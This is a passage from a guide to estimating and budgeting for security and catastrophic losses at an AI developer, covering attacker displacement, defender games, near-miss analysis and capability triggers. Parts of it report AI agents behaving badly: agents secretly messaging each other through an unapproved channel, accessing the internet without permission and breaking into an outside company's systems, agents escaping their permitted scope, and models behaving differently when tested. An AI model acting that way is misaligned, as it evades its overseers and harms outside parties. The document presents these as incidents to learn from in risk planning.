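The loss models so far assume that next year's losses will come from the same process as past ones, whatever the organisation does to protect itself. That is reasonable for hardware failures but not for theft, because a thief who finds one door locked may try another. A planner estimating losses from theft therefore has to consider how thieves will react to the locks.

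### A test for sorting hazards

Planners can sort the sources of loss by asking whether each one responds to their defences, and whether it has a past from which to count:

| Responds to defences? | Past cases to count? | Kind of loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Random hazard | A flood or power failure at a data centre |
| Yes | Yes | Adversarial threat | Theft of customer records for ransom |
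| Yes or no | No | Unprecedented incident | A failure of a kind that no developer has had |

The same type of attack can fall into different rows depending on who carries it out. A criminal who sends one fraudulent email to a million companies hardly notices whether one of them has trained its staff, so for that company the emails behave much like a random hazard. A spy who wants one particular developer's model will study that developer's defences and look for a way round them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns investors about nation states, insiders and people who might get themselves hired under a false identity. Better firewalls could make that last route more attractive. (AI agents that get round their own developer's safeguards are harder to place in the table.)

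### Why a storm's frequency is separate from the defences

Engineers estimate flood losses with a product of three factors:

expected loss = chance of the event × chance that the defences fail × cost if they fail

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains where each factor in flood risk comes from. Records of river flow give the frequency of floods, engineering studies give the chance that a levee fails, and data on buildings give the cost. If a town raises its levee by a metre, the river records still apply, because the levee doesn't affect the rain. The town only has to recalculate the chance that the levee fails. Even with floods, people may adapt, since better protection can encourage building on the flood plain, which raises the cost of a flood.

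When the threat is an attacker, the first factor, the chance of an attack, depends on the other two. Attackers look for targets that are weakly defended and whose loss would do serious damage, so the chance of an attack on each target changes whenever the defender strengthens one of them. The council therefore rejected the simple product for calculating terrorism risk. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate each factor conditional on the others, but not that multiplying the factors could represent the feedback between them.

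### Protecting one of two targets

Suppose that the invented developer's $500 million incident is a theft. Each year there is a 4% chance that a capable attacker tries to steal either the customer records, with a 50% chance of success, or the developer's best model, with a 40% chance. Either theft would cost $500 million. The attacker chooses the likelier success, so the expected annual loss from theft is

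0.04 × 0.5 × $500 million = $10 million,

as in the earlier versions. Suppose also that $1 million a year of security spending on one target lowers the chance of success there by 8 percentage points. (All these figures are invented.)

If the developer spends $5 million on protecting the records, the chance that an attack on them succeeds falls from 50% to 10%, so the attacker goes for the AI model instead. The expected loss is then 0.04 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $8 million, so the $5 million has reduced it by only $2 million. A random-hazard model assumes the attack still comes at the records, so it predicts an expected loss of $2 million and a saving of $8 million.

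It could also divide the $5 million so that the chance of success is 25% at both targets. The table gives the expected annual loss for each choice under three assumptions about the attacker:

| Invented defence | Always attacks the records | Switches to the weaker target | Switches, but gives up if both chances are below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 million on the records | $2 million | $8 million | $8 million |
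| $5 million divided between both | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |

Using the random-hazard model leads to the wrong choice of defence. It also undervalues the divided defence if attackers can be deterred altogether. The National Research Council describes both errors: an analysis overstates what a defence achieves if it ignores switching by attackers, and understates it if it ignores deterrence.

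Protection can even raise the expected loss. If theft of the model would cost the developer $1.5 billion, and the attacker still cared only about the chance of success, protecting the records would shift the attack to the model and raise the expected loss from $10 million to $24 million.

*Nature plays with dice* derives a general version of this contrast for cases where the benefit of protecting a site is proportional to the money spent there. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, whereas the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

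### What replaced hijackings

The best-known evidence that attackers switch methods comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at several types of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the number of attacks of each type using past numbers for all types, then tested whether the pattern shifted when a new policy began. After the detectors arrived, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

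Even if kidnappings replaced hijackings one for one, the detectors may have saved lives, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full aircraft. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention methods, calls airport screening "Promising", but that rating covers only hijackings, not any attacks that replaced them.

Displacement may also be less common than this case suggests. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long line of crime research that finds displacement "far from inevitable". Sometimes crime also falls in places that received no new protection. Whether offenders switch depends a good deal on how similar the alternatives are in skill, cost and reward. Someone who steals passwords for money can try another company within minutes, so switching is more likely for this kind of theft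 than for many street crimes.

A planner can allow for partial switching with

saving = cost of the attacks that stop × (1 − share that move × cost of a moved attack relative to the original)

In the invented example, the expected loss from the recorded attacks falls by $10 million, but all of those attacks move elsewhere and cause 80% as much loss there, so the saving is only $2 million. If half the attackers gave up instead, the saving would be $6 million. No study gives a share of attacks that move which an AI developer could simply copy, so it makes sense to calculate the saving if none, half or all of them move. A security measure that pays for itself only if none move is unlikely to be worth its cost against a determined thief.

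If a ransom gang gives up on the hypothetical developer and attacks a hospital instead, the developer saves money, but the public may not.

### How fixed attack probabilities mislead

After 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security built models that assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, much as forecasters do for weather. Its 2006 bioterrorism model ranked 28 biological agents by working through 17 stages of an attack. According to the National Academies, experts supplied a probability for every outcome at every stage, including which of eight kinds of target the terrorists would choose.

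The National Research Council, part of the same institution, reviewed the model in 2008 and advised against using it, partly because of mathematical errors and partly because of how it represented terrorists. The council argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. Analysts can estimate attackers' goals, knowledge and resources. They should then work out which target such an attacker would pick, and repeat this for each defence under consideration.

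Ezell and co-authors disagreed in 2010, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so the probabilities of terrorist attacks are not fundamentally different from those of reactor accidents or storms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, which may be more than the defender knows.

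Their main example has two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which would cut them to 200,000. An analyst who knows only these chances will predict plan B and put all the protection there. But an attacker who can find out beforehand that B would fail will try A instead. The expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, depend on what the attacker can test:

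| Attacker can test in advance | Protection only against B | Protection split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Only B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is splitting the protection. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation. If the attacker turns out to know little, splitting does worse than another option would have, as the top row shows.

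They also claim that the defender in this example is safest when the attacker can test both plans, because testing deters some attacks. Their own figures do not support this. Fewer attacks would take place, but the chance of a successful one would be 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker could test neither plan. A company that publishes details of its defences may discourage some thieves, but it also helps the others choose how to attack.

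#### How a loss record can point to the wrong defence

Another of Brown and Cox's examples matters for anyone working from a loss record. The figures are hypothetical:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

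Type B is easier for both groups, but it looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushes everyone towards type B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. A developer's record can mislead in the same way if amateurs make most attempts on one system and professionals most attempts on another, so it should include the attacker's skill wherever investigators can judge it.

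None of this rules out probabilities. The National Research Council noted in 2010 that some experts still accept them for narrowly defined attack scenarios, and that game-theoretic alternatives could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity. Ezell's side could also answer that analysts can include the attacker's likely knowledge in their estimates. Brown and Cox say such estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts do not. Their objection is strongest when a defender is choosing which target to protect, and much weaker when nobody is choosing between targets.

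### Totals over many attackers can be more stable

An insurer with thousands of customers mostly needs to know how many attacks there will be and how large they will get. Ordinary statistics may work quite well for totals like these.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. They took data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which was recorded as killing 2,749 people. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500. They fitted heavy-tailed curves to the remaining attacks with at least ten deaths, and repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data to allow for chance.

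Under the power law, each deadly attack had about a 0.0027% chance of being as large as the one in New York. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 = 0.30, or 30%.

A lognormal curve gave 11%, a third type of curve 19%, and a power law with a flexible threshold 35%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range for the last one is 18% to 67%. Still, all four estimates imply that an attack of this size was not extremely unlikely. The fitted power law has a tail index of about 1.4, so its mean is finite.

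The pattern held for forty years while groups, weapons and defences changed. Displacement may help explain this. A worldwide total includes both hijackings and kidnappings, so it may not change much when attackers switch from one to the other. The record also reflects the effect of past defences, because it lists only attacks that got through.

The number of attacks was far less stable than their relative sizes. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 therefore depended heavily on the assumed number of attacks:

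| Deadly attacks a year | Chance of at least one as large as New York in ten years |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4% to 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% to 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% to 94% |

Other statisticians questioned the method when the journal published it. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports doubts that terrorist attacks are independent and follow one unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold in the long run, and that their estimate does not account for the effect of new defences or predict where the next attack will happen.

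These results suggest that a developer should use many companies' records over a long period to estimate how large attack losses are, but use recent years to estimate how often they occur. Neither estimate will show which of its own systems the developer should protect.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit on security spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a widely cited limit on how much to spend on protection in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company faces a given expected loss from a security breach and can spend money to make the breach less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the likelihood by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

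One of the curves they considered gives a simple result. Suppose the expected loss without extra spending is E, and spending *z* reduces it to E × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is

E × *e*^(−*kz*) + *z*

which is lowest at *z* = ln(*k*E)/*k*, as long as *k*E is above 1. As a share of the expected loss, the best spending is ln(*k*E)/(*k*E). This share can never exceed 1/*e*, or about 37%.

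For the invented developer, with an expected loss of $10 million from severe incidents, the limit is $3.7 million a year. The best amount may be much lower:

| Each $1 million cuts the remaining chance by | Best yearly spending | Chance of a severe incident afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 2% |
| 20% | $3.6 million | 0.9% |
| 50% | $2.8 million | 0.3% |
| 90% | $1.4 million | 0.1% |

Optimal spending is zero when protection hardly works, and it falls again when protection works so well that a little is enough. So 37% is a ceiling, and a company that treats it as a target will often overspend. The ceiling also applies only to spending on prevention, and the developer still has to pay for the breaches that happen.

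The ceiling depends on several assumptions, the most important here being that attackers do not react. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed, so their model treats attacks as random hazards. Spending on one system is worth less than the model implies if attackers switch targets, and more if good defences deter them.

Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, proved that the ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Some projects don't meet this condition. Suppose the invented developer could cut the chance of a severe incident from 2% to 0.2% by moving its most sensitive work to an isolated network for $8 million a year, and that half a network would protect nothing. The project would reduce the expected annual loss by $9 million, so it would be worth doing even though it costs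 80% of the original expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about average cost, and they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses. If a $500 million theft would bankrupt a developer, the developer has good reason to spend beyond the ceiling. A developer that counts harm to its customers as well as to itself also has good reason to spend more, because including that harm raises the expected loss. The ceiling sets no limit if the expected loss is infinite.

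### Setting a budget with an attacker-defender game

An attacker-defender game drops the assumption of a fixed attack. In the usual version, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defences, at least roughly, before choosing a target. The planner works backwards from the attacker's choice:

1. List the targets, with the chance of a successful attack on each and its cost.
2. List the ways of dividing a given budget among them.
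3. For each division, find the target that the attacker would choose.
4. Keep the division with the lowest expected loss.
5. Repeat for larger and smaller budgets, and pick the one with the lowest sum of spending and expected loss.

For the invented developer with two targets, the best division brings the records down to the model's level and then lowers both together:

| Yearly spending | Chance of success at each target | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
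|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% and 40% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1.25 million | 40% | $8 million | $9.25 million |
| $3.75 million | 30% | $6 million | $9.75 million |
| $5 million | 25% | $5 million | $10 million |
| $8.75 million | 10% | $2 million | $10.75 million |

The best budget is $1.25 million, all of it for the records. Beyond that point, the developer has to spend on both targets to save anything more, and each additional $2 million saves only $1.6 million. Under the random-hazard model, the developer would have spent $5 million on the records, and the last $3.75 million would have saved nothing.

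But if the attacker gives up once both chances fall below 30%, spending slightly more than $3.75 million would remove the whole $10 million expected loss. The right budget is therefore either $1.25 million or about $3.75 million, depending on what the attacker would do instead of attacking this developer. A criminal looking for money has many other possible victims, while a foreign intelligence service that wants one of the few most capable models has few other targets.

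Developers face both kinds of attacker, so a planner should solve the game for each and look for a budget that does reasonably well against both. For bioterrorism, the National Research Council suggested a version with a third move, in which the defender responds to the attack with whatever resources it bought beforehand. This version helps planners compare prevention with incident response.

These games require the planner to specify what the attacker wants and can see. If the planner assumes the attacker cares about success but the real one cares about damage, the planner may protect the wrong system. With dozens of systems and several routes into each, there are also too many possible attacks to solve the game exactly. A rough game with five targets is still useful because it can show when a proposed measure would only move the attack elsewhere.

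Measures that reduce the cost of any successful attack avoid much of this difficulty. If the invented developer deleted old customer data, kept tested backups and could shut down stolen credentials quickly, a theft might cost $400 million instead of $500 million, whichever target the attacker chose. That would cut the expected loss by 20% in every row of the table. Brown and Cox favour spending on resilience in this way because it does not require guessing where the attack will come.

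### Why old attack costs date quickly

Attackers also get better tools, and AI is now improving some of them very fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It measures progress by the length of the tasks, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. By May, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

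If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is about 5.9. At the faster rate, a three-year loss record would begin when models could only complete tasks about 200 times shorter than they can now.

These figures measure capability in tests, not attacks on companies. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of their ability. AISI also ran simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview finished one of these in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. But the networks had no active defences, and the models were given initial access. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before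 attackers exploit them.

Nobody knows how attack losses will respond to this growth, but even a weak response would spoil a historical average. Suppose that losses grow only as the fourth root of task length. At the 4.7-month rate they would still rise by about 56% a year, and by the lag formula used earlier for firefighting costs, a five-year average would cover only 32% of next year's expected cost. If losses grew as the tenth root, it would cover about 61%. (Both exponents are invented.)

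Trout, Koyejo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about insuring AI agents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). They expect models built on past claims to lag behind the technology and the data to lose value quickly. Several of them work for insurers or for a company set up to underwrite AI, so they have a commercial interest in new methods, but their argument about lag does not depend on that interest. They propose using current performance tests as a partial substitute for claims data, much as companies already hire security testers to break into their systems.

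A developer can do the same for the chance that an attack succeeds. If testers using the latest available models break into a system in 6 of 20 attempts, 30% is a better starting point than the success rate of attacks from three years ago, though with so few attempts the true rate could easily be 15% or 50%. The tests do not measure how often real attackers will try, so the developer still has to estimate that from recent records across the industry. Older records remain useful for estimating the cost of a breach, because notifying a million customers costs about the same however the attacker got in.

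Budgets also need updating more often than once a year. If a developer drafts its security budget six months before the year begins, 18 months will pass before that year ends. At the 4.7-month doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. The developer could hold back part of the budget until midyear and decide where to spend it after a new round of tests.

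## Budgeting for incidents that have never happened

Past thefts show how much a theft can cost, even though the next one may be hard to predict. For an incident that has never happened, the planner knows only how long it has gone without happening. This is weak evidence, but it supports better estimates than the historical average, which is zero.

### What an empty record allows

Suppose that the invented developer has gone ten years without its $500 million incident and does not know the 2%. The average of those years puts the yearly probability at zero. Three other calculations use the same record:

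- Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years, one with an incident and one without. For *x* incidents in *n* years it gives (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), here 1/12.
- The Jeffreys estimate adds one imaginary year containing half an incident. It gives (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), here 0.5/11.
- The 95% upper limit is the yearly probability at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

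The table multiplies each probability by $500 million:

| Years without an incident | Average | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace's rule | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% ($0) | 16.7% ($83 million) | 25% ($125 million) | 77.6% ($388 million) |
| 10 | 0% ($0) | 4.5% ($23 million) | 8.3% ($42 million) | 25.9% ($129 million) |
| 50 | 0% ($0) | 1.0% ($5 million) | 1.9% ($10 million) | 5.8% ($29 million) |

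Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate each start from a prior, an assumption about the probability made before looking at the record. Laplace's prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while Jeffreys' gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Even after ten empty years, Laplace's rule gives almost twice the budget that the Jeffreys estimate does. The upper limit marks roughly where the record begins to count against a probability, and is not itself an estimate. After two empty years the limit is near 78%, so the record rules out very little. The developer would need 149 empty years to bring it below 2%.

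The invented developer's true probability is 2%, so all the non-zero figures for ten years are too high. After ten years, the Jeffreys estimate cannot be lower than 4.5%, so it overstates any smaller risk. A planner can also inflate the estimate by accident. If the planner lists ten kinds of $500 million incident that have never happened and applies the formula to each, the total comes to $227 million a year instead of $23 million, though the record is the same. It is better to make one estimate for all unprecedented incidents together and then divide it among the kinds.

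Every figure in the table is also based on the assumption that next year will resemble the past. If the developer expects to run five times as many agent tasks next year as in each of the past ten, those ten years amount to only two years of activity at the new level, and the upper limit is again 78%.

### Near misses

A planner who cannot count disasters can count the events that came close to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has done this since 1979. Its precursor programme looks for events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if more equipment had failed:

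1. Staff collect the reports that plants must file about faults and unusual events, along with inspection findings.
2. They screen out the reports that had little bearing on the risk of core damage.
3. For each remaining event, they calculate the chance that it would have ended in core damage, given what had already gone wrong.
4. If the chance is at least one in a million, they record a precursor, though some types of event have a higher threshold.

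According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. In one of the ten, a Texas reactor lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency generators started as intended. The core was not damaged, but analysts estimated the chance of damage at four in a million.

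To turn near misses into a yearly frequency, the planner adds up these chances and divides by the length of the record:

yearly frequency ≈ (sum of the chances that each near miss would have become severe) / (years of record)

Suppose that in four years the invented developer had 20 minor near misses, each with a 0.1% chance of becoming severe, and two serious ones with a 3% chance each. The sum is 0.08, so the estimate is 2% a year. If the two serious ones had a 10% chance instead, the estimate would be 5.5%. (These figures are invented.)

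Real precursors are just as uneven. Hunter counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* describes a longer record, in which the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold, and three had a chance of core damage above one in ten. Those three must account for at least a third of the combined risk. The usual mistake is to track the number of near misses, which mostly reflects the mild ones, even though a year with one alarming event can be worse than a year with thirty trivial ones.

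Nobody can say how accurate the NRC's totals are, because there are hardly any accidents to compare them with. No US commercial reactor has had a core-damage accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly aims to measure the risk from all plants together, which is easier than measuring it plant by plant. AI developers would need to share their near misses to measure their combined risk in the same way.

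#### Recording the attempts that failed

For AI agents, an obvious near miss is an attempt to do something forbidden that a safeguard blocks. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the chance of an escape into two parts:

chance of escape per attempt = chance that the agent tries something out of scope × chance that its surroundings let it succeed

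If agents tried to leave their permitted scope 20 times in a million tasks and succeeded once, a developer who logged every attempt, not just the escapes, would have 20 events instead of one. That is enough for a rough estimate of how often agents try. Testers could then attack the safeguards to measure how often attempts succeed.

Few organisations publish such data. Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's surroundings allowed an effect outside the approved limits. None of the evaluations reported everything needed to estimate the whole process, and only 20 recorded both how often agents broke their limits and how often they stopped safely. Bouke warns against treating the two factors as separate properties of the agent and its surroundings, because an agent that meets a barrier may change what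 it tries next.

#### The warnings before July 2026

OpenAI had several near misses before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another through an unapproved channel and accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An outage in early July led to repairs. Testing then resumed, and the break-in followed within days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the behaviour began more than two months before the incident.

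The information existed but had not reached the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message channel or understand what the agents' communication meant. In its technical report, the company concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Analysts doing a precursor analysis in June would have asked what else had to fail before the agents reached someone else's systems. Two barriers had already failed: the one separating the agents from each other and the one separating them from the internet. The remaining protections were those systems' own security, OpenAI's monitoring and whatever restraint the agents had. The event should therefore have received a high score, even though it had caused no damage.

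Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and outsiders do not know how many similar alerts came to nothing. But pausing is cheap compared with a severe incident. Suppose stopping an evaluation for three days costs the invented developer $200,000 and would prevent a $500 million incident. The developer should then stop whenever the chance of that incident is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500, even if nearly all such pauses turn out to be false alarms.

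### Fault trees and event trees

Near misses reveal only those paths to disaster that events have already partly followed. Fault trees and event trees let analysts examine others. In a fault tree, analysts start with the disaster and work backwards, asking what could cause it and what could cause each of those failures, until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. For two independent failures with probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is *pq* if both must occur and *p* + *q* − *pq* if either is enough.

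An event tree works forwards from an initial fault through each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose that agents at the invented developer reach a forbidden network four times a year. The monitor misses 20% of these cases, staff fail to notice 25% of those by other means, and 10% of the remainder find an outside system they can break into. The frequency of a severe incident is

4 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.02 a year, or about 2%.

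The typical error is to treat the safeguards as independent. If whatever fools the monitor also fools the staff, the 25% becomes 100% and the answer rises to about 8%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, though, because five factors have ten pairs that could be linked and ten factors have 45.

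The record of nuclear power is a rough check on the accuracy of these trees. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, their first large application, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the study covered US designs and Chernobyl's was very different. But three of the five melted after a single tsunami knocked out power at one site, and a tree with independent branches leaves out that kind of shared cause.

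A tree also omits anything its makers did not think of. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can largely list a reactor's failure modes in advance, but not those of a general-purpose AI system. Models that cover only selected scenarios may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A planner can use a lower bound to show that a budget is too small, but not that it is large enough.

### Expert estimates

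The numbers in a tree often have to come from people's judgment. The most ambitious recent attempt to collect them for AI is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage, each with the same structure:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

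The researchers followed six steps. They chose a set of scenarios, broke each attack into stages, and estimated the risk without AI from past data. They then picked tests of AI ability that could serve as evidence, asked how each factor would change once an AI model could pass tests of a given difficulty, and combined the answers by simulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the term "key risk indicator" for a test score that serves as indirect evidence of risk.

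For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of about 50 questions, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two.

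The experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew their peers disagreed. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. Even with high scores, all nine experts could be wrong, because the scores measure consistency and not accuracy.

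Asking an AI model to play the experts is cheaper, but the model's answers differed from those of the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, while its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the resulting estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

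Testing experts on questions with known answers shows roughly how far to trust their estimates. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer, it often does so only about half the time. Planners can ask their own experts a few questions with known answers and give more weight to estimates from those who do well, although skill at these questions may not carry over to incidents that have never happened.

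#### How to combine the answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of the invented developer's incident at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The median is 2%, the mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 1.6%. Multiplying these by $500 million gives $10 million, $28 million and $8 million. If the planner thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice for an expected annual loss. But 72% of that loss comes from the most worried expert's estimate, so the planner should first find out that expert's reasons.

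Ranges matter as much as best guesses. To turn an expert's range into a mean for quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

In an invented example, an expert gives a lowest value of $1 million, a best guess of $10 million and a highest value of $500 million, and the mean is $90 million. If the expert lowers the highest value to $100 million, the mean falls to $23.5 million, even though the best guess stays the same. Similarly, in two of the study's nine scenarios, the total risk seemed to fall when attackers got help from AI, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

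Planners can also combine expert judgment with a record that contains no incidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Bayesian methods start from expert opinion and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose the experts estimate a 2% chance of an incident each year, and the planner gives their opinion the same weight as 50 years of data. The estimate then counts as one incident in 50 years. Ten years without an incident would lower it to 1/60, or 1.7%, and an incident in the eleventh year would raise it to 2/61, or 3.3%. This estimate swings less than a trailing average, but the choice of 50 years is itself a judgment, and a planner who sets it too high will learn too slowly.

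### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario tests whether the organisation could survive an incident, without estimating how likely the incident is. The planner describes one severe but believable incident, lists its costs month by month, and compares them with the money that would be available. The planner then makes the scenario worse until the organisation would fail, to find out what would fail first.

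For the invented developer, the story might be an incident that closes its main product for 60 days at a loss of $3 million a day, requires a $50 million investigation, and leads to $270 million of legal claims two years later. Of the $500 million total, $230 million falls due within months. If the closure lasted 120 days, these early costs would rise to $410 million. A developer with $300 million in cash could cover the early costs of the 60-day closure but would run out of money during the 120-day one, so the length of the closure matters more to its survival than the size of the claims.

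Scenarios tend to be too mild because people struggle to take seriously anything much worse than what they remember. The US government used to run a regular stress test on the huge mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008. House prices had fallen further than the test assumed, and the regulator had not updated the model's estimates of how many borrowers would default.

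Failing a scenario is more informative than passing one, which proves little about safety in general. Planners also cannot work out from a scenario alone how much to spend on prevention, because that depends on how likely the incident is.

### Budgets that change with a stated capability

When a new AI model may change the risk within months, the planner can decide in advance what will happen to the budget. A capability trigger works like this:

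1. Name a capability that would make a severe incident more likely, such as breaking into a defended network without help.
2. Choose a test for it and a passing score.
3. Write down what changes at that score, for example a larger reserve, more monitoring staff or a pause.
4. Test every new model, including those for internal use, and repeat the test during training.

The fourth step matters because a trigger that applies only to public releases comes too late for incidents during testing. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. CyberScoop reports that the company will now apply its safety tests to such models too. Staff will receive alerts within 30 minutes of a problem, and unresolved problems will pause the work automatically.

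Most developers' safety frameworks already contain triggers, but these usually call for safeguards and do not mention money. Murray and colleagues criticise this approach because it measures capability instead of risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. Jackson and colleagues add that many triggers use vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". They contrast these phrases with California's law SB 53, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

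Test results are also noisy. If the trigger is 10 passes out of 20 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 60% will still miss the trigger about 13% of the time. Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Hiring takes time, so the trigger has to come well before the dangerous level. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a trigger at half the dangerous task length gives less than five months' notice.

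A sliding scale avoids some of these faults. If the invented developer's estimate of the yearly chance rose from 2% to 4% to 6% as the score improved, its expected loss from severe incidents would go from $10 million to $20 million to $30 million, and one unlucky test would change the budget less. Jackson and colleagues describe a related proposal to trigger action when the estimated probability of harm, rather than a capability, passes a limit. This ties the trigger to the quantity that matters, but the trigger then depends on all the estimates behind that probability.

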